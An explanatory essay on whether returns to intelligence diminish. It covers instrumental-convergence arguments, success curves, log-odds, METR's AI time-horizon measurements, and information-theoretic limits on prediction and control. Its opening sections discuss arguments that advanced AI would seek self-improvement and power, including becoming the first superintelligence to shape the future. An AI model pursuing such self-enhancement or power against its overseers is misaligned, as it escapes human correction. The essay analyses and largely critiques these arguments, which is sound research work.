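# Diminishing Returns to Intelligence in Achieving Goals

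## What returns to intelligence are

Returns to intelligence are the gains in success that an agent gets from becoming more intelligent. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Returns diminish when each increase in intelligence adds less to the agent's chance of success than the one before, and they are zero when no amount of extra intelligence would help. A firm choosing between a brilliant applicant and a competent one has to judge how much the extra intelligence would help. Most recent writing on returns to intelligence comes from people thinking about machines far more intelligent than humans.

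Much of that writing starts from the claim that such machines would try to improve themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reasoning its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A more intelligent agent makes better decisions, which make it more likely to achieve its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. Many kinds of agent should therefore want cognitive enhancement, even if their final goals differ. A subgoal that serves almost any final goal in this way is called a convergent instrumental goal. Bostrom listed several exceptions. An agent has no reason to seek forms of intelligence that are useless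 for its goal, may need little intelligence of its own if it has reliable expert advice, and may prefer less intelligence if gaining more takes time, effort or storage. He gave cognitive enhancement a "very high" instrumental value only when an agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps these exceptions, according to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

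### What the claim assumes

In each of the exceptions, the return is too small to justify the effort or resources required. In Bostrom's Dutch book example, an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Making its beliefs coherent would prevent this, but that takes work, and an agent that never meets a cunning bookmaker, or that doesn't bet, gains very little from it. Bostrom's other example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The animal will never again have to decide where to go, so that part of the brain is no longer useful enough to justify the resources needed to keep it.

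Omohundro's argument also depends on the size of the gains, though less visibly. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that self-improvement should matter so much to a machine because a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, performs better "forever". Even a small gain adds up to a large one over an endless future, but not for an agent whose goal will be settled within days. He also said that removing irrationalities is worthwhile if it doesn't use too many resources, which implies that the gain has to be weighed against the resources used.

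*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes two claims. Goal Realization holds that having certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would try to get those things. Whether the second follows from the first depends partly on the size of the return. Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence connects the two with the word "implying", and J. Dmitri Gallow also objects to this step in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, even before considering the odds of failing. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would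 delay the milk by stopping to improve her mind first.

Gallow goes further and argues that, if we treat an agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, we should think she is no more likely than not to choose to enhance her own cognition. This result is less useful than the distinction behind it, because nobody builds an agent by drawing its desires at random. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may well end up wanting to do that task. Some of his results also depend on which decision he supposes the agent faces.

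The law professor Peter Salib gives a stronger form of the claim than Bostrom does. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he sets out the standard argument for AI risk, in which a more capable system accomplishes any final goal more effectively than a less capable one. He observes that most forecasts of AI risk therefore assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so as far as it could. The strong form is false if taken literally, because a person who has worked out noughts and crosses never loses, and even a far more capable mind would draw with them every time. Salib himself doubts that AIs would improve themselves because he thinks the improved system might not share the original's goals and might destroy it, just as people fear that advanced AI might destroy them. This risk could deter an agent from improving itself even if the returns were high, so his argument doesn't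 settle how high they are.

### Return and marginal return

Cognitive ability is how well an agent predicts, plans and searches, whatever produces that ability. Bostrom describes intelligence in nearly the same way, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". For a fixed goal, and with the agent's information, time and means also fixed, let P(I) be the probability that an agent of ability I succeeds. The return to a rise in ability from I₁ to I₂ is P(I₂) − P(I₁). The marginal return is the gain from the next unit of ability, or in the limit the slope of P at the agent's current ability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same sense in a passage featured in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*.

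P also has a maximum, the probability ceiling, which is the chance that the best possible agent would succeed with the same information, time and means. If you succeed 80% of the time and the ceiling is 85%, more intelligence can add at most five percentage points, so the shape of the curve between those two values hardly matters.

Bostrom's note on the value of information helps to show where returns to intelligence come from. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Information that will never change any of your decisions therefore has no value to you. Likewise, extra intelligence helps only by changing an action that the agent would otherwise have got wrong, so it adds nothing where the obvious action is already the right one.

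An agent with a single goal lowers its chance of success by some amount when it spends time on self-improvement instead of on the goal, so improvement is rational if it raises that chance by more. A low return is therefore not enough to stop an agent from improving itself, even if its goal is modest, unless the return is smaller than that loss. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again and then run test after test, with steeply diminishing benefit each time. He says it would keep going as long as it had nothing better to do with its resources.

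### Three curves

People arguing about returns to intelligence tend to switch between three relations. The success curve, P(I), describes how success at a goal depends on cognitive ability. The resource curve describes how cognitive ability depends on resources such as computing power, data and research money. The reinvestment curve describes how an agent's cognitive ability affects the ability of the next system it can build, or its own ability after it rewrites itself.

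The resource curve can flatten while the success curve stays steep. A chess program must examine several times as many positions to look one move further ahead, because the possibilities multiply with every move, so equal additions of computing power extend its search by less and less. Against an equally strong opponent, though, searching slightly further ahead can be enough to win a good share of the games. The success curve can also be flat while the resource curve is steep. If an agent's cognitive ability could be doubled without using any more resources, its results would not change at noughts and crosses, or at fetching milk from a shop whose location it already knows.

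*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three views, including the "intelligence fizzle", which Yudkowsky does not hold. The argument for it moves from one curve to another. Its premise is that most search problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in performance. It infers that an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself will get back only about log(w), so repeated rounds of self-improvement soon add almost nothing. In the accompanying scenario, a civilisation that can build a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann finds that they accomplish only logarithmically more than one did, because the easy discoveries are gone. The premise relates computing power to performance on a task, the inference relates cognitive work to the agent's own ability, and the scenario relates the number of able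 minds to scientific output. You could accept the premise in full and still think that a million von Neumanns would transform physics. Yudkowsky says that the step from the arguments to the scenarios is open to dispute.

The reinvestment curve has its own literature, on what Yudkowsky calls cognitive reinvestment. The best-known hypothesis there is the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Even if true, the thesis would not tell us how much the added intelligence helps in achieving goals. For example, an agent that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly could keep increasing its intelligence without getting any better at the game.

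An agent deciding whether to spend resources R on its own mind has to multiply two of the slopes:

dP/dR = (dP/dI) × (dI/dR)

The left side is the gain in probability of success from one more unit of resources. The right side is the slope of the success curve times the slope of the resource curve. If either slope is close to zero, the product is too, unless the other slope is very large.

### Why intelligence has no unit

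Nobody knows how to measure I, the intelligence term in that formula. Cognitive ability has no unit comparable to the metre for length. If one agent does better than another at everything, we can say it has more cognitive ability, but not how much more. Often each agent is better at something, and then we can't even rank them. Any scale that preserves the order is as legitimate as any other.

Whether returns to intelligence diminish depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success with some amount of computing power, and that chance rises by ten percentage points with each of the next four doublings. Returns are constant per doubling but diminish per operation, since the fourth doubling takes eight times as much additional computing as the first and adds the same ten points. Both descriptions are correct. The proportionality thesis has the same problem, because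 equal increases on one scale are unequal on another. A claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

Two quantities do not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. One is the probability ceiling, since a goal that nobody can reach more than 85% of the time has that ceiling on every scale. The other is the product dP/dR = (dP/dI)(dI/dR), in which the unit of I cancels. An agent can therefore decide whether to improve itself without measuring its intelligence, provided that it can estimate how the money or time spent would change its probability of success. This cancellation does not help us estimate how much a mind far more intelligent than ours could achieve, so the literature uses proxies.

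Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but it is the input to the resource curve, and ability is the output. A better algorithm gets more ability out of the same number of operations. A plot of success against computing power combines the resource curve with the success curve, so it can't show which of the two is bending.

Search depth, the number of steps ahead that a system examines, is closer to ability itself. It works fairly well as a measure for one program playing one game. But two programs that look equally far ahead can play very differently if one judges the resulting positions better, and most goals outside games aren't divided into countable moves.

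Prediction accuracy can be measured in almost any domain, but a score depends on both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the outcome is. Everyone who predicts fair coin tosses, for example, scores 50% on average, regardless of intelligence. Accuracy also leaves out planning, and some people who forecast well plan badly.

Game ratings come nearest to a real unit of ability. The Elo system, which chess uses, converts the difference d between two players' ratings into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) for the stronger one, counting a draw as half a win. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a gap of 400 about 0.91, whether the players are beginners or champions. But a rating is calculated from a player's results, so if we use it to measure ability, ability leads to winning by definition, and we learn nothing about returns in that game. We also learn nothing about returns elsewhere,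 because a chess rating doesn't measure how much better a player would be at curing a disease than a lower-rated one.

Human percentiles show how people rank, but not how far apart their abilities are. IQ scores have the same limitation, because test makers convert ranks to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100. Percentiles also can't measure how far a machine surpasses the best human. Bostrom makes a related point about personality. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us because we take our scale from the human range, but they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. If ability is like that, then comparisons between people cover only a short stretch of the curve relating intelligence to success, which could be steep there and flat beyond it, or the reverse. Not everyone agrees that the curve extends far beyond the human range;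 the AI researcher François Chollet denies that intelligence is an unbounded quantity.

### Where the success curve might flatten

Writers who expect returns to level off point to five limits, which can overlap in a single problem. Noise is the part of an outcome that depends on chance events no available observation reveals, so even the best possible predictor makes some errors. Scarce data means there are too few past cases to learn from, so an actual predictor falls short of the best possible one however carefully it reasons. Chaos is the tendency of some systems, such as the weather, to magnify tiny errors in measuring their starting state until a forecast is useless. Computational complexity is a limit because, for some problems, the number of steps any known method needs grows so steeply with the problem's size that a vastly faster thinker can handle only slightly larger cases. Physical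 action covers everything that thought cannot replace, including experiments that cannot be rushed, materials, construction, and the consent of other people.

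## Probability and log-odds as two ways to measure the gain

Whether returns diminish depends on how we measure success as well as how we measure intelligence. Suppose a hospital raises the survival rate of an operation from 90% to 99%, and later to 99.9%. In probability, the second improvement is a tenth as large as the first (0.9 percentage points versus 9). But each improvement cuts the death rate by a factor of ten, and the second may have taken just as much skill.

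The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p/(1−p). At 90% they are 9 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, in this section the natural logarithm. They are zero at 50%, negative below that, and grow without limit as p approaches 1. Engineers often count "nines" instead. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

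| Probability of success | Log-odds | Nines | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | | |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 40 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2 | 9 | 2.40 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 4 | 0.09 | 2.30 |

The gains in log-odds are almost equal, while the gains in probability shrink sharply. When success is nearly certain, nines and log-odds give similar results, since each nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds. But when success is unlikely, the two measures differ. An agent that improves from 1% to 10% gains 2.40 in log-odds, exactly as much as one that improves from 90% to 99%, but only 0.04 of a nine. Nines are therefore a poor measure for tasks that an agent usually fails.

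Log-odds are a good way to measure evidence because of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief after an observation. If an observation is ten times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by ten and so adds 2.30 to the log-odds, whatever you believed beforehand. The evidence is equally strong for someone who starts at 50% and someone who starts at 99%, but the first person's probability rises 41 points, to 91%, while the second's rises less than one point, to 99.9%.

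In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a goal is either achieved or missed, every percentage point of probability has the same value, so moving from 50% to 51% is worth as much as moving from 98% to 99%. Log-odds measure skill or evidence, but the value of that skill depends on how much it raises the probability of success. Showing that an agent's log-odds rise steadily with its ability therefore doesn't show that its returns are steady.

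A gain that has shrunk can still be large when the stakes are high. If an airline operates a million flights and 99% of them land safely, raising that rate to 99.9% prevents 9,000 crashes. Raising it again to 99.99% prevents another 900, a tenth as many, but any airline would still pay a great deal for that improvement.

### The insurer's profits

An argument from online discussions of AI uses an insurer to show that returns diminish sharply. The insurer sells a policy that pays $1,000,000 if some event happens, and the client will pay at most $100,000 for it. When the insurer is 90% sure that the event won't happen, the expected payout is $100,000 and the expected profit is zero. At 99%, the expected payout falls to $10,000, which leaves a profit of $90,000. At 99.9% the profit is $99,000, and at 99.99% it is $99,900. These three improvements add $90,000, $9,000 and $900, and further accuracy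 can't raise the profit above $100,000.

The argument wrongly assumes that a better forecaster becomes more confident about every client. If 10 applicants in 100 are going to make a claim, better forecasting can help the insurer identify them but can't make them safe. Suppose the insurer sorts applicants into safe and risky, misclassifies a fraction e of each group, and insures only those it thinks are safe. Its expected profit on 100 applicants is then $9 million − $18 million × e. The insurer earns $7.2 million at an error rate of 10%, $8.82 million at 1% and $8.982 million at 0.1%. The gains are $1.62 million and then $162,000, so even after this correction, the second tenfold cut in errors adds only a tenth as much profit as the first.

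The argument depends on the premium staying at $100,000 however well insurers learn to predict, and on the number of clients staying fixed. Suppose instead that the second-best insurer sets the price at its own break-even point, and the best insurer is always one nine ahead. When the rival is at 90%, the price is $100,000 and the best insurer makes $90,000 on each policy. When the rival reaches 99%, the price is $10,000 and the profit per policy is $9,000, but many more people will buy insurance at the lower price. If every tenfold cut in price brings in ten times as many clients, the best insurer earns $90,000 from one client, then $9,000 from each of ten, then $900 from each of a hundred, so its total gain stays the same. Demand won't always respond that strongly, and the supply of clients runs out eventually, but the shrinking profits came at least as much from the fixed price and number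 of clients as from prediction itself.

The example also includes only one kind of bet, on a question that the insurer already answers correctly nine times out of ten. A forecaster that became much smarter would probably gain more on questions it had almost always got wrong. Going from 1% to 99% on a new question is worth far more than going from 99.9% to 99.99% on an old one, and there are plenty of questions that nobody can answer yet. Finally, the insurer never reinvests its profits, whereas an agent that repeatedly bets its winnings can turn a small edge into a large one. The example shows only that returns diminish on a single bet at a given price once the bettor is already good at it.

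### Ability with a ceiling

A simple formula helps to separate the effect of the scale from the effect of a real limit. Let a be the agent's ability, and let c be the probability ceiling:

p(a) = c / (1 + e^(−a))

With c = 1, the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability a, so each unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds at every level of ability. With c = 0.7, even a perfect agent fails 30% of the time.

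| Ability a | p when c = 1 | Gain | p when c = 0.7 | Gain | Log-odds when c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | | 0.350 | | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.617 | 0.267 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.101 | 0.687 | 0.071 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.698 | 0.011 | 0.84 |

Measured in probability, both agents show the same pattern of diminishing returns, with gains 70% as large under the lower ceiling. In log-odds, the agent with c = 1 gains 2 in every row, while the agent with c = 0.7 can never pass 0.85 and has almost reached it by a = 6. Switching to log-odds can therefore make returns look steady if they were shrinking only because success was nearly certain, but not if the world limits the probability of success to a value below 1, because that limits the log-odds too.

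In the same formula, an agent that nearly always fails gets increasing returns from ability. When c = 1, raising a from −6 to −4, then to −2 and then to 0 produces gains of 0.016, 0.101 and 0.381. The curve is steepest where the agent succeeds half as often as the ceiling allows, and it flattens on both sides. Whether more intelligence will help cure a disease depends a lot on whether current efforts are far below that midpoint or well past it.

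This example is an illustration. Real success curves may have a different shape, and the formula does not include the resources needed to raise a.

### Plans with many steps

The extra nines matter much more when success depends on doing many things right in a row. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which must work, and failures are independent. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan fewer than three times in 100,000. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time. The second nine therefore adds 37 percentage points and the third adds 54, even though the third improves each step by only 0.9 points. The gains then shrink, to about 9 points for the fourth nine and less than 1 for the fifth.

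A ten-step plan in the formula above, with c = 1, behaves in the same way. When each step has ability a = 0, the plan almost never works. Raising a to 2 adds 0.28 to the plan's chance of success, raising it to 4 adds another 0.55, and raising it to 6 adds another 0.14. The plan gains most from the second increase, whereas a single step gains most from the first. Returns still diminish eventually, but the longer the plan, the later this begins.

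An agent may also respond to better accuracy by attempting longer plans. With 99% accuracy per step, it can take on a plan of about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half. With 99.9% accuracy it can take on 693 steps, and with 99.99%, 6,931. If longer plans are worth more, each added nine may be worth at least as much as the last, in which case returns do not diminish. They do diminish for an agent that only wants to carry out the 69-step plan.

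Two things weaken the case for extra nines. First, agents can often check a step and retry it. If a step works 90% of the time and failures are independent and easy to notice, allowing a second attempt raises the success rate to 99%, so retrying can substitute for skill. Second, ceilings also multiply across steps. If each of ten steps had a ceiling of 0.7, the plan would have a ceiling of 0.028, however accurate the agent. Long plans raise the value of intelligence only when intelligence can make their steps nearly certain.

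### How task length measures difficulty

AI researchers use nearly the same formula to measure real systems. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced its version in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a large set of software tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks about eight times each, and related the agents' success to the time the people had needed. If t is the human time for a task, their equation is

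log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here h is the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the formula from the last two subsections with c = 1 and β × (ln h − ln t) in place of a. Kwa and colleagues liken it to item response theory, the statistics behind many exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, whereas exam statisticians estimate it from the answers.

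The equation explains why a model's 50% and 80% horizons can be so different. In March 2026 METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at only about an hour and ten minutes. Going from a 50% to an 80% chance of success means raising the log-odds from 0 to 1.39. The slope for Opus 4.6 is about 0.59, so halving the length of a task adds only 0.41 to the log-odds. Reaching 1.39 takes between three and four halvings, which makes the task about ten times shorter. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be 18 minutes and the 99% horizon about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

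The gap was smaller a year earlier, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses these figures to estimate that it takes two doublings of the horizon, or 14 months, to get from a model that can do a task half the time to one that can do it 80% of the time. For Opus 4.6 it would take 3.4 doublings. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found that the horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, 3.4 doublings would also take a little over 14 months, assuming the slope stays the same.

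If an agent had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, as in a plan with many steps, its chance of success would fall exponentially with the task's length. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. That would be 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the measured 15, but nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, more than three times the measured figure. Something besides a constant failure rate must be involved. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length for people vary widely in difficulty for AI agents. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts won't help much with the tasks it always fails.

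The same progress can look exponential, steady or diminishing depending on which quantity we plot. Suppose a model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles four times while the slope stays at 0.59. The horizon grows sixteenfold. On a one-hour task, the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 with each doubling, while the probability of success rises in shrinking steps, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 77% and 84%. For somebody whose work consists of one-hour tasks, the model's chance of success has risen by two thirds, so a chart of horizons may lead them to overestimate how much more useful the model has become.

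METR's analysis also shows how a ceiling affects a real measurement. AI agents occasionally fail trivial tasks. An ordinary logistic curve treats such failures as nearly impossible, so the fitted curve becomes flatter to accommodate them. When METR replaced the results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR then tried multiplying the curve by 0.995, that is, setting c = 0.995, because people also seem to fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. This version predicted held-out tasks about as well as the original, so we can't yet tell from the data whether these models have a ceiling just below 1 or none at all. The difference matters a great deal for a plan with a thousand steps.

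Human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost evenly elsewhere. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the same criticism of AI capability measures in general. The criticism also applies to log-odds, because they depend on which tasks you choose.

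The two measures can rank the same gains differently. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points, by 23 against 22, but the longer ones improved more in log-odds, by 1.28 against 1.05. Log-odds are more informative about where the agents got better at the work, while percentage points show how many more tasks out of a hundred now get done. The kind of work also mattered, as the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

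Critics have questioned whether the 50% horizon is a good guide to usefulness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% a low bar and pointed out that models have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. He is right that you can learn little about reliability from a 50% horizon, but how much reliability you need depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can test an attempt in a minute may be satisfied if half of them work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at actual work and found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. He attributes this to benchmarks using tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier. If so, the success curve can be steep on a benchmark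 and much flatter in real work.

### Why fixed benchmarks flatten

Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, flatten as models improve because no model can score above 100%. On a set of equally hard questions, a model whose ability rose steadily would score 50%, then 88%, 98% and 99.8%, as in the table above, so its progress would seem to stall even though it was still improving at the same rate. Benchmark designers delay this by mixing easy questions with hard ones, though Kwa and colleagues note that individual benchmarks have been saturating increasingly quickly. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence, since scores would flatten whether or not returns were diminishing.

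METR's horizon avoids the problem only until models reach the longest tasks. Its tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length. In a set with one task each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, solving one more task doubles the horizon, so a steady rise in the number of solved tasks makes the horizon grow exponentially. *How to game the METR plot* objects that, given the logistic curve, one additional solved task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. Once a model can solve most of the longest tasks, the task set can no longer put a firm upper limit on its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't trust any measurement above 16 hours.

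METR replaced the measure in November. In the rest of the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Like a perfect score, a score of zero can hide large differences in ability. The models could be just short of producing a useful design or nowhere near it, because under the formula for ability, a model at the bottom of the curve can improve a great deal while its success rate barely changes.

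## Limits from noise and scarce data

Noise and scarce data both cause errors in forecasting, but more intelligence can reduce only the errors that come from scarce data.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Suppose a forecaster has to predict a number Y, such as a patient's blood pressure next year, from information X, such as the patient's age and medical history. The best possible predictor gives, for each value of X, the average of Y over all cases with that value. Call this average m(X). No other rule based on X alone has a smaller expected squared error. A real forecaster, who has seen a limited number of past patients, uses some other rule f(X). For a new patient,

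E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

where E means the average over all cases. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the learning error. There is no third term because, for every value of X, Y falls above and below m(X) by amounts that average to zero, so the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the forecaster's mistakes.

Suppose the irreducible error is 60 and a forecaster's learning error is 20, for a total of 80. Halving the learning error three times lowers the total to 70, then 65, then 62.5. Each halving may take as much skill as the one before, but it removes half as much error, and the total cannot fall below 60.

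Learning error has two causes. A rule may be too simple or start from false assumptions, which statisticians call bias, or it may fit accidents of the sample, which they call variance. Better reasoning helps with both, since a good analyst picks a rule complex enough to fit the real pattern but simple enough to estimate from the available data.

Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs X. If the forecaster adds a blood test to the patient's records, the irreducible error may fall. It can be hard to tell whether a persistent error is irreducible or could be reduced with more training examples or a better model, and social scientists still argue about this for predictions of how people's lives turn out.

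If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and you call heads on a fraction h of the tosses, you are right with probability 0.7h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.4h. Always calling heads maximizes this at 70%. Calling heads on 70% of tosses, to match the coin, gives only 58%. No agent can do better than 70% without information about the individual toss, such as the coin's speed and spin as it leaves the thumb.

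Someone who doesn't know the coin's bias can learn it quickly. Calling whichever side has come up more often, and guessing when they are level, is right 50% of the time before any tosses, 58% after one, 66% after ten, and almost exactly 70% after a hundred. A brilliant statistician who knows something about how people make trick coins may do better than this rule after three tosses, but after a hundred there is almost nothing left to gain.

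### Why thinking cannot add information

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The mutual information between two variables, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits you learn about one by observing the other.

Let W be some fact about the world, D the data that depend on it, and T anything that an agent works out from D alone, by any method. The data-processing inequality is

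I(W; T) ≤ I(W; D)

Thinking about data can't add information about the world that the data lack. If a security camera records a 3 and an 8 on a number plate as identical blurs, no analysis of the picture will separate them. If software "sharpens" the blur into a clear 8, that 8 is a guess based on what number plates usually look like. An agent can also use background knowledge, but that knowledge came from other data, so the inequality applies to everything the agent has ever observed. The same limit applies to decisions. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) explains that adding noise to an experiment can't lower the smallest expected loss a decision-maker could achieve with its results.

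The inequality limits the best possible thinker, and most thinkers are far from that limit. An encrypted letter contains everything the original did, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines a measure of how much information a particular class of predictors can get out of data. Computation can create information in this sense by putting data into a form that a limited observer can use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example.

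Processing data can help even when nobody has hidden the information in it. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves this for a program that learns to sort cases into two classes from a limited number of labelled examples. The proof uses a transformation that never lengthens a vector and preserves the distance between the classes. Applying it before training lowers the program's error rate, and enough unlabelled examples are sufficient to find it. The transformed data contain no more information than the originals, but they have less irrelevant variation.

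Greater intelligence probably improves prediction mostly by narrowing the gap between what the data contain and what a given thinker can extract from them. The room for improvement is close to zero for someone with a hundred tosses of a coin, but it may be very large for a biologist with a million genomes.

### What information is worth to a gambler

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956) worked out how much money a gambler who reinvests his winnings can make from a given amount of information. In his example, a private wire brings the gambler the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while he can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, he stakes everything and doubles his money with every bet.

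Now suppose that the wire is right only 70% of the time. Staking everything still maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.4 per bet. But one loss ruins him, and after ten bets he has a 97% chance of being broke. Kelly had him stake a fixed fraction f of his wealth instead. A win then multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so if he wins with probability q his long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

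G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest at f = 2q − 1, which is 40% when q = 0.7. It is then 0.7 × log₂ 1.4 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.6, or about 0.119 bits per bet, so his wealth grows by about 8.6% a bet and doubles roughly every eight and a half bets. If he staked 80% instead, his wealth would shrink in the long run, although the odds would still favour him.

The 0.119 bits also equal the mutual information between the wire's messages and the results. Kelly proved in general that when the bookmaker takes no cut, side information raises the gambler's highest possible growth rate by its mutual information with the outcome. With a cut, the rise can be smaller but never larger. If a winning dollar earns only 90 cents, for example, a wire that is right 52% of the time is worth nothing, because the gambler needs to win 52.6% of his bets to break even.

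| Accuracy of the wire | Best stake | Growth per bet (bits) | Wealth after 20 bets at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 1 × |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 1.5 × |
| 70% | 40% | 0.119 | 5.2 × |
| 80% | 60% | 0.278 | 47 × |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | about 1,600 × |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | about 1,050,000 × |

Each extra ten points of accuracy adds more to the growth rate than the last ten did, and the effect on wealth is far larger. Kelly's gambler therefore has increasing returns to accuracy, unlike the insurer in the earlier example. These increasing returns depend on reinvestment. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar every time, and his expected profit is 2q − 1 dollars a week, so each point of accuracy adds the same two cents.

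Neither gambler, however clever, can get more information from the wire than it carries. A gambler who already gets all 0.119 bits per game can improve only by finding another source.

### What information is worth to a controller

Agents usually want to change the world as well as bet on it. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar bound for control. They measure control by how far it reduces a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller looks first, like a sprinkler with a moisture sensor. Their bound is

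ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy when the controller C observes the system, and I(X; C) is the information that C gathers about the system's initial state X. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any blind action could achieve, starting from any distribution of states. Each bit the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best blind action could.

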